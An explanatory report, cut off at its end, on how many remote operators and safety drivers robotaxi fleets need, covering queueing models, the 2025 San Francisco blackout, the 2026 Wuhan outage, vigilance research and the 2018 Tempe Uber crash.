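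For their taxi estimate, the researchers assumed that each car drives 70,000 miles a year, that a job takes one minute, and that the support desk reaches full capacity only 0.1% of the time. They took the rate of difficult moments from Cruise's 2018 disengagement report, which counts the times the automated mode ended because of a failure or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Cruise averaged one disengagement every 5,205 miles. With batches of 500, remote support took more people than putting a safety driver in every car until the fleet reached roughly 1,000 cars. Smaller batches broke even with fewer cars.

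These inputs imply about two disengagements an hour for 1,000 cars, which would keep about 16 operators busy on average. Nearly all the other operators would be there to handle the next batch. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that remote staff can replace safety drivers efficiently, but it also shows how expensive large batches make staffing for a small fleet.

They also estimated how many operators would be needed at the busiest hour if every vehicle in the ten largest US metropolitan areas drove itself, using Waymo's 2018 rate of one disengagement every 11,154 miles. New York would need 27.1 times the batch size, Los Angeles 21.5 times and Phoenix 10.9 times. With batches of 100, New York would need 2,710 operators on duty for its 9.3 million vehicles. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the traffic of Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times the operators. Operators would be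 busy 87% of the time in New York and 73% in Phoenix, because batches arrive more often in a larger city and the workload is steadier.

Both headcounts depend on the assumption that disengagements can stand in for requests for remote help. Requests are probably much more frequent, because a car can request help choosing a lane without disengaging. The relationship between batch size and staffing does not depend on that assumption.

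### Every car in the United States

Goodall applied Erlang C to all driving in the United States. He estimated that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday day shift, and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. He assumed each vehicle would need help once every 397 hours, which is Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate converted to time, and each request would take an operator five minutes. On those assumptions, 19,072 remote operators could support the whole country.

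That figure counts people employed. Goodall added the two 12-hour shifts together and doubled the total to allow for days off, so it corresponds to about 9,500 positions across the day and night shifts combined. Goodall also assumed that any operator could help any car in the country, although rival companies would be unlikely to share operators.

Goodall set the safety target so that a car would need help and find no operator free no more often than a human driver suddenly becomes incapacitated, which he estimated from medical events among airline pilots at about once in 4.3 million hours. If a car requests help once every 397 hours, only about one request in 11,000 can find no operator free. When he tightened the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the number of operators rose by only 6.3%.

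The increase is small because of scale. Goodall also estimated that 208 remote operators could support the distance Uber's drivers covered worldwide in 2018, again with five-minute requests. His method puts about 52 of them on duty at once, for an offered load of about 28. Nearly half of the operators on duty would therefore be spare, compared with only about a twentieth in the national estimate.

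The request rate and handling time change the national estimate far more than the safety target does. If requests took one minute, 4,074 operators would be enough, and if they took ten, the country would need 37,538. With one five-minute request an hour, the number rises to 7.2 million, more than the 4.4 million people then employed as drivers in the United States. With the rate and handling time from the 3,000-car example, the same method gives about 360,000 employees. Goodall acknowledged that the disengagement rate was a stand-in for a request rate that nobody had published, so 19,072 is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

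### Remote driving of trucks

A simulation of freight in the Dutch province of South Holland shows that remote driving needs far more people per vehicle. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) modeled a day of delivery tours using data from truck diaries and assigned 1% of the tours to remote drivers. When a truck is ready to leave a stop, a remote driver takes it over, drives it to the next stop and then becomes available for another truck. In the model, remote drivers can drive for up to four and a half hours before a 45-minute rest, which they can split into shorter breaks.

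With 0.6 remote drivers per truck, the trucks completed all their tours with almost no delay. With 0.5, they waited about 4 to 10 minutes on average. With 0.3 and a nine-hour shift starting at 5 a.m., trucks that queued waited about 85 minutes on average, and the day's work took 86% longer to finish. But when the center stayed open for 24 hours from midnight, a ratio of about 0.3 kept average waits to 4 to 12 minutes, because departures were more spread out.

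Remote driving takes up much more of a person's time per vehicle than remote assistance, which helps explain why there is one remote driver for every 1.7 trucks but one remote assistant for 150 cars. The average truck tour lasted about 7.4 hours, including about 3.7 hours of driving, so each truck needed a person's full attention about half the time. A car that needs 30 seconds of advice every two hours takes up 0.4% of a person's time. Each truck therefore needs about 120 times as much of a person's time as each car, before counting takeovers and rest.

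The savings in the simulation come entirely from the time trucks spend loading and unloading, when an ordinary driver would be waiting with the vehicle or doing other work. Madadi and colleagues left that other work out of the model. If somebody still has to secure the load or sign for the goods, the company saves less than the 40% of labor that a ratio of 0.6 suggests. Fleets that drive nearly all day, such as long-distance fleets, would also save less.

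### Fan-out

Robotics researchers approach the same problem from the operator's side and ask how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, call this number the fan-out and relate it to how long a robot can work and how long a person spends interacting with it. A common version of the formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

FO is the fan-out, and NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT, the interaction time, is how long a person needs to restore that performance. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to NT/IT others. In the 3,000-car example, each car runs for 7,170 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, so the fan-out is 7,170/30 + 1 = 240.

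Dividing 3,000 cars by 240 gives 12.5 operators, which equals the offered load, so fan-out leaves no spare capacity. This staffing would work if each car asked for help just as an operator finished with the last. When requests arrive at random, some cars have to wait, and at this staffing level the queue would grow without limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) accordingly presents the formula as an attempt to predict an upper bound.

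The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar scene. An operator who switches cars has to find out where the new one is, what surrounds it and why it has stopped. If that takes 20 seconds before the 30 seconds of useful work, the fan-out falls from 240 to 144. The offered load rises to 20.8, so a desk of 20 operators that had seemed ample could no longer keep up. Fuller models add both delays to the interaction time, but a company has to measure them with real operators because it can't work them out from the length of the advice.

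Neglect time is also hard to measure. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that existing fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how the person behaves. For example, a robot may be able to run alone for ten minutes while a nervous supervisor checks it every two. Better software would let the robot run alone for longer, but the supervisor might still check it just as often.

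### The assumption of independent requests

All of these calculations assume that requests are mostly independent, so one car needing help barely changes the chance that another will need it at the same moment. Erlang C and the square-root rule assume this directly. Daw and colleagues allow many jobs to arrive together, but their staffing estimates assume that the batches arrive independently of one another. In the Dutch simulation, truck schedules make mornings busy, but a problem with one truck does not cause a problem with another. Fan-out treats each robot as a separate task.

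Even ordinary call centers depart from this assumption. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017. The number of calls in a given ten-minute period varied from day to day much more than it would if calls were independent, especially at busy times, so the square-root rule would have left the line short of staff. In the paper's model, the cushion is proportional to the load raised to a power between 0.5 (the square-root rule) and 1 (where larger desks gain no advantage). The power estimated from the 311 data is about 0.6. If a robotaxi fleet's requests behaved the same way, quadrupling the fleet would require 2.3 times the cushion instead of twice as much, and the square-root rule would fall much further short on a day when a single event stopped hundreds of cars.

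## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

When one cause affects many vehicles, their requests arrive together, and a desk with ample staff for an ordinary day can fall behind within minutes. This correlated demand can determine the most staff a fleet needs at once. The most detailed public record of such a surge comes from a power failure in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

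On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights across much of the city went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go and waits at the intersection until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog of requests formed.

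In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- **From noon:** Some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests rose well above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections and added to the congestion.
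- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.
- **The next day:** Service resumed, except where the power was still out.

Waymo did not explain why the surge came hours after the first signals failed. Before the surge, at 2:20 p.m., the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

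More serious delays followed around the time of the surge. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

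Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Over the five hours, the calls would have occupied one phone line about half the time. A few people assigned only to emergency dispatchers could probably have answered promptly, even when calls came close together, though someone would still have had to move the cars. California has since begun requiring an answer within 30 seconds.

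The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked the city's transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency, but it acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, which stopped new trips but did not clear the streets.

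### How many cars stopped

Waymo reported 1,593 stops by the 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or about 1.9 stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary of a March 2026 city supervisors' hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both incorrectly report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, counting stops as vehicles.

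The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautioned that its total includes stops with other causes, such as congested merges and erratic drivers. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals the cars crossed.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 stops ended in a manual retrieval. That fits the 62 retrievals a Waymo spokesperson reported to KQED and the "at least 63" in SFCTA's summary. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

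None of these figures measure how long the cars blocked traffic. A two-minute wait and an hour in a live lane each count as one stop. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled vehicles as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the totals three weeks later, but its representatives declined to give the durations at the March hearing. Without the durations, nobody outside the company can work out how many more agents would have kept the streets clear.

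### The arithmetic of a surge

Waymo has not published how many requests its agents received that evening either, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose a blackout affects 1,000 cars. Each asks for help every three minutes, which is 40 times as often as in the normal-day example, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The offered load is:

a = (1,000 / 3) × 0.5 ≈ 167 operators

As on a normal day, that number only keeps up on average. The square-root rule with β = 2 gives 193.

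If 70 operators are on duty and no other city needs them, they can answer 140 requests a minute. The cars would send about 333 a minute if they got help without waiting. The table assumes that all 1,000 cars are driving when the surge begins and that each drives two and a half minutes on average before it needs help.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that joins the queue |
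|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 776 | 154 | 1.1 minutes |
| 2 | 635 | 295 | 2.1 minutes |
| 5 | 436 | 494 | 3.5 minutes |
| 10 | 362 | 568 | 4.1 minutes |
| Eventually | 350 | 580 | 4.1 minutes |

The remaining 70 cars are receiving help at any moment. The queue levels off because a stopped car sends no new requests, but by then almost two-thirds of the fleet is stopped. A typical wait is about twice the commission's two-minute threshold.

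Real streets may be worse, because the calculation assumes that a stopped car does not hold up any other. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival may then spend 30 seconds advising a car that cannot move until someone helps the one in front.

A large fleet also loses much of its usual staffing advantage in a blackout, because every car in the area has the same problem at once. Twice as many cars there would need almost exactly twice as many operators, even if the company's fleet had not grown elsewhere.

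### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, according to *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports that at least 100 cars stopped. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

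One rider, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car halted on an elevated section of a ring road. Nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

Other riders had different experiences. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one got through on the car's SOS button within seconds and then got out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another said the system kept cutting off his SOS calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. These accounts are consistent with a support line that still worked but was badly understaffed, though three riders are too few to establish that.

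Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central systems than had their driving software fail. 凤凰网科技 also describes a fault in the cloud system. Baidu had still not published the specific cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily.

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day, and its cars returned to some outer districts about four months later. A few weeks after the outage, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving, so even robotaxi companies whose cars had not failed could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Authorities resumed approvals in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente,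 2026). That month the Chinese company Momenta obtained a license to test in Shenzhen, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). A company that had hired and trained remote staff for a larger fleet would have had to pay them through the pause, even though it could not add the cars they were meant to support.

### Faults in shared systems

According to Waymo, the cars in San Francisco could still reach its agents, but there were too few agents to answer promptly. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the connection failed there, and more remote operators would have made little difference because they could not have seen the cars or sent them instructions.

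A fault of this kind moves the work to engineers, telephone staff and roadside crews. An engineer who restores the shared system may release every car at once. Until then, someone has to go to each car. If 100 cars each take a roadside worker 30 minutes, including travel, that is 50 hours of work. Clearing the roads would take ten workers five hours, or 50 workers one hour. These figures are assumptions, and congestion from the stopped cars would lengthen travel times.

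How the cars behave without a connection therefore matters more than the number of remote operators. Zhu said disconnected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes.

A single disaster can also cause both problems. Smith notes that if the San Francisco blackout had brought down all wireless communication, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance. An earthquake might knock out traffic signals, cut wireless service and block the roads that crews would use.

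### The Beijing hailstorm

Safe stops helped during a smaller surge in Beijing. When hail struck the city in September 2025, fallback systems pulled Pony.ai's robotaxis over to the side of the road. Yu Fei (a pseudonym), a remote assistance operator interviewed by Wong, had to check that each car had stopped safely and call any passengers still inside. She did this for several hours and described the work as "tense and incredibly busy".

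Wong doesn't report how many cars or operators were involved, so the staffing ratio that day is unknown. But a car that had reached the roadside could wait for Yu's check without holding up an ambulance.

### Remedies

The rows below roughly compare the main remedies, using the example of 1,000 cars and 70 operators. Each row changes one assumption and shows the queue after it has leveled off.

| Change | Cars waiting | Average wait |
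|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 4 minutes 9 seconds |
| 140 operators instead of 70 | 160 | 34 seconds |
| Half as many requests per car | 160 | 69 seconds |
| Half the cars withdrawn | 80 | 34 seconds |
| Two-thirds fewer requests, or two-thirds of the cars withdrawn | Almost none | Under a second |

**More staff on call.** Keeping 193 operators on duty around the clock would take more than 800 employees, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. A company can instead call people in, but they have to arrive quickly. In the example, the queue reaches 85% of its final length within five minutes, so anyone who needs 15 minutes to log in starts after most of the cars have stopped. Late arrivals can still shorten a surge that lasts all evening. According to KQED, Waymo's representatives told the supervisors that the company can add remote agents as needed and has improved its staffing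 for major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added.

Answering urgent requests first changes who waits but does not shorten the average wait. If a tenth of the requests in the example were urgent, operators could reach them almost immediately, while the other cars would wait about 4.6 minutes instead of 4.1. To do this, the company needs a reliable way to tell which car is blocking an ambulance. Waymo told the supervisors that it was creating a triage system. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which he has seen across the industry, may have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have.

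If operators could keep up, the 1,000 cars would send 60,000 requests in three hours, all with much the same question. A single instruction to the whole fleet could replace most of the individual answers. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells its cars why the signals are dark and reduces their requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Instructing every car at once seems the cheapest remedy for a blackout, but a mistake in the instruction affects every car in the region, while an agent's mistaken answer affects only one.

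Waymo is also refining its confirmation checks so that cars cross dark intersections more decisively. But police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that asks for help less often has to interpret an officer's signals correctly by itself. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The recall shows that the cars' judgment at such intersections was not yet reliable, though it does not show that dropping checks caused the problem.

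Waymo has repeatedly withdrawn its vehicles from service early since the blackout. Five days after it, the company paused Bay Area service over a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026 it stopped service in several cities, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports.

Withdrawing only part of a fleet before a storm may not keep the remaining cars from breaking down or blocking roads. Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road in the Bay Area before a storm on November 18, 2026, but one still blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company stopped the service at about 11 a.m. Five days later, with more severe weather in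 the forecast, it paused the service from 4 a.m., according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

A company has time to do this before a forecast event, but not before a substation fire or an earthquake. The cars also need enough charge and a clear road to get home. On July 4, 2026, Waymos ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). No remote agent can help a car with an empty battery, so someone had to go to each of those cars in person.

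### Waymo and its critics

Koopman told Fortune that the San Francisco stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began having trouble. Waymo's own timeline partly supports him, since about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension, and the ambulance encountered the disabled car during that time. But the city's reports peaked after the suspension, so stopping at 5 p.m. would probably have shortened the disruption without preventing it.

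Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center and once advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she and Koopman would both require companies to get more permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman would also require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

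City officials object most to doing Waymo's work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned how the city could rely on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, answered that the operators' location had made no difference in the blackout. Jain's answer is plausible with regard to the backlog, because an operator abroad clears as many requests as one in California if the connection holds.

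Waymo apologized at the hearing and took responsibility for the communication failures. In its filing, however, it called the blackout "a novel challenge" and argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. The city's records weaken that argument. On June 8, 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

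SFMTA asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area, and to have companies test those plans with city agencies. The surge arithmetic supports that request, but the plans should depend on how many cars a single event could stop in one place, since 1,000 cars in one city can overwhelm a desk that could easily handle the same number spread over ten cities.

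## How well do safety drivers catch the system's errors?

While a safety driver is aboard, the main risk is an error that the driver does not notice in time. A stopped car is a minor problem because the driver can move it. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people are bad at watching for rare events, yet companies have relied on safety drivers for millions of miles of testing. Public records show how often some supervised cars crash, but not what share of the system's errors their drivers catch.

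### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines and missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

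Participants missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low until the end. Those who took a break recovered fully. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone call. After an hour, the caller urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Warning people in advance to expect more skips at certain times had no effect.

Shalev calls the decline drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that accuracy fell by only about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

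Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, discusses three possible causes: observers may demand stronger evidence before they report a signal, become worse at telling signals from the background, or stop paying attention for a while. The cause matters to a company choosing a remedy. A camera can detect a driver who looks away, but it may miss one who faces the road while thinking about something else.

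Driving is also more varied than watching a pointer. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. Mackworth's half hour is therefore a weak basis for setting the length of a safety driver's shift, but his result is a good reason to expect some misses.

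### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. In a 1969 experiment that the 2025 review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more frequent, participants caught a higher proportion of them and raised more false alarms.

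Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose that p is the share of events that are errors. An observer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should act only if:

probability of the evidence given an error / probability of the evidence given no error > (1 − p)/p

The threshold is 1 when half of all events are errors and 999 when one in a thousand is an error, so at the lower error rate the observer should ignore all but the clearest evidence. The table applies this rule to an observer with fairly good perception, for whom errors and normal events differ by three standard deviations on average.

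| Share of events that are errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 21% |

The observer's perception is equally good in every row. A safety driver should do better than the last row suggests, because hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nothing. If the driver treats a miss as a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the threshold returns to about 1. But the driver would have to keep acting on weak evidence after months in which it almost always turned out to be a false alarm.

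In Mackworth's vigilance experiment, the pointer skipped 36 times an hour. Goodall converted Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate to one every 397 hours, which is about 14,000 times rarer than the skips. A safety driver at the wheel 40 hours a week would have had one disengagement about every ten weeks. Training can help, since people who first practiced with frequent signals did better after signals became rare.

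### Experiments on taking over

A driver who notices an error still has to act on it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. At 45 mph, a car travels about 180 feet in 2.72 seconds.

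The longest takeover times came from drivers who had plenty of time, so a slow takeover does not always mean the driver was inattentive. The table shows how much other conditions changed the average takeover time within the same study.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
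| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies.

A safety driver often gets no request to take over, because the system has not detected its own error. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request. Their mean was 2.40 seconds, and the mean for Level 2 automation, where the driver is supposed to be watching, was 2.14 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers left out participants who never reacted, which makes the averages too low. They also warn that crashes depend on unusually slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot be used to estimate how likely a crash is.

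Only five of the studies used real cars. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less urgency to respond. Most studies also tested the same people more than once, and people respond faster the second time. A safety driver may go weeks without an emergency, which a short simulator session can't reproduce.

Drivers can respond quickly but badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites studies in which fast takeovers came with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. Boredom adds to the difficulty. For *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), researchers put 20 people in a Ford simulator with nothing else to do and, based on earlier work, expected signs of fatigue within 15 minutes. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*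 (2024) used brain activity recorded on a test track and found more fatigue and underload with Level 3 automation.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, was at the wheel. The most complete account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

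| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
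| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterward |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without predicting her path correctly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made it suppress hard braking for one second, because false alarms could cause violent maneuvers. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert the operator.

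Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, which left the operator as the only backup. It did so partly because its radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the emergency braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver was looking down toward the console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

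The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In the takeover experiments, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond in urgent situations, so some attentive drivers would have braked too late to stop but would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

The same trip also shows how much an alert helps. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She responded normally to an alert but failed to monitor the road, which illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring.

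The agency called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little attention to a system that rarely fails. Trust built up over months is a better explanation than a decline in vigilance during the shift, since the streaming began before the car reached public roads and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had traveled it about 50,000 times. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) cites research suggesting that attention may fall as drivers come to trust the vehicle. Wang Juan, a Baidu safety operator, told Sixth Tone that she felt insecure when her coach let go of the wheel, but grew more assured as she saw the car handle difficult traffic.

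### One operator and little supervision

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change would let it run more cars. The same workforce could now staff twice as many cars, but each operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. There was also no longer a colleague in the car who could help watch the road and might have objected to the operator using a phone.

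At its Tempe center, Uber employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors for 40 cars, or about 6.4 operators per car and 16 per supervisor. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the others. The true number was probably higher, because Uber mostly checked people it already suspected. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

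Random checks would have taken less than one full-time job. If each of the 40 cars drove 16 hours a day, reviewing 1% of the footage would have taken about 6.4 hours a day. The operator on this trip looked down a third of the time, so ten random moments would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one when she was looking down. One downward glance proves little, but several in ten moments would have justified watching more.

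When Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, it changed most of these arrangements:

| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift |
| Required break | After 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
| In-cabin camera | Recordings that supervisors rarely reviewed | A chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to the supervisor |
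| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

In the staffing formula, a two-person crew raises the number of people aboard per car from 1 to 2. The four-hour limit need not raise it further, because the two can cover an eight-hour shift by swapping seats. They could swap every half hour, which would fit Mackworth's findings better than two-hour stretches. But the second person still has other work and may trust the car as much as the driver does. Because the two talk to each other and share the same months of uneventful driving, their misses are unlikely to be independent, so together they would probably miss more than the 4% of errors expected if each missed 20% independently.

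### Disengagement reports

A falling disengagement rate in the reports that companies file in California can mean that the software has improved or that drivers are noticing fewer of its errors, since a driver who never looks up has no takeovers to report. If the pedestrian in Tempe had crossed a few seconds later, the operator's last 19 minutes would have counted as automated driving without a disengagement.

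The reports also depend on each driver's judgment about when to take over and how to classify the takeover. For ten seconds after taking control of an Uber car, the operator could press a tablet icon marked "Critical" for a possible hazard or "Autonomy" for a harmless oddity. At Baidu, according to Sixth Tone, safety operators decide whether to steer away when another driver forces a merge or a sprinkler truck sprays the road. Baidu's programmers use each takeover to improve the system, so a cautious driver is useful to them, but the extra takeovers make the car look worse when companies are compared.

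A company can find out which takeovers were necessary by replaying each one in simulation without the driver's intervention. Finding the errors a driver missed requires searching the recordings of trips on which nobody reported anything.

### Tesla's record in Austin

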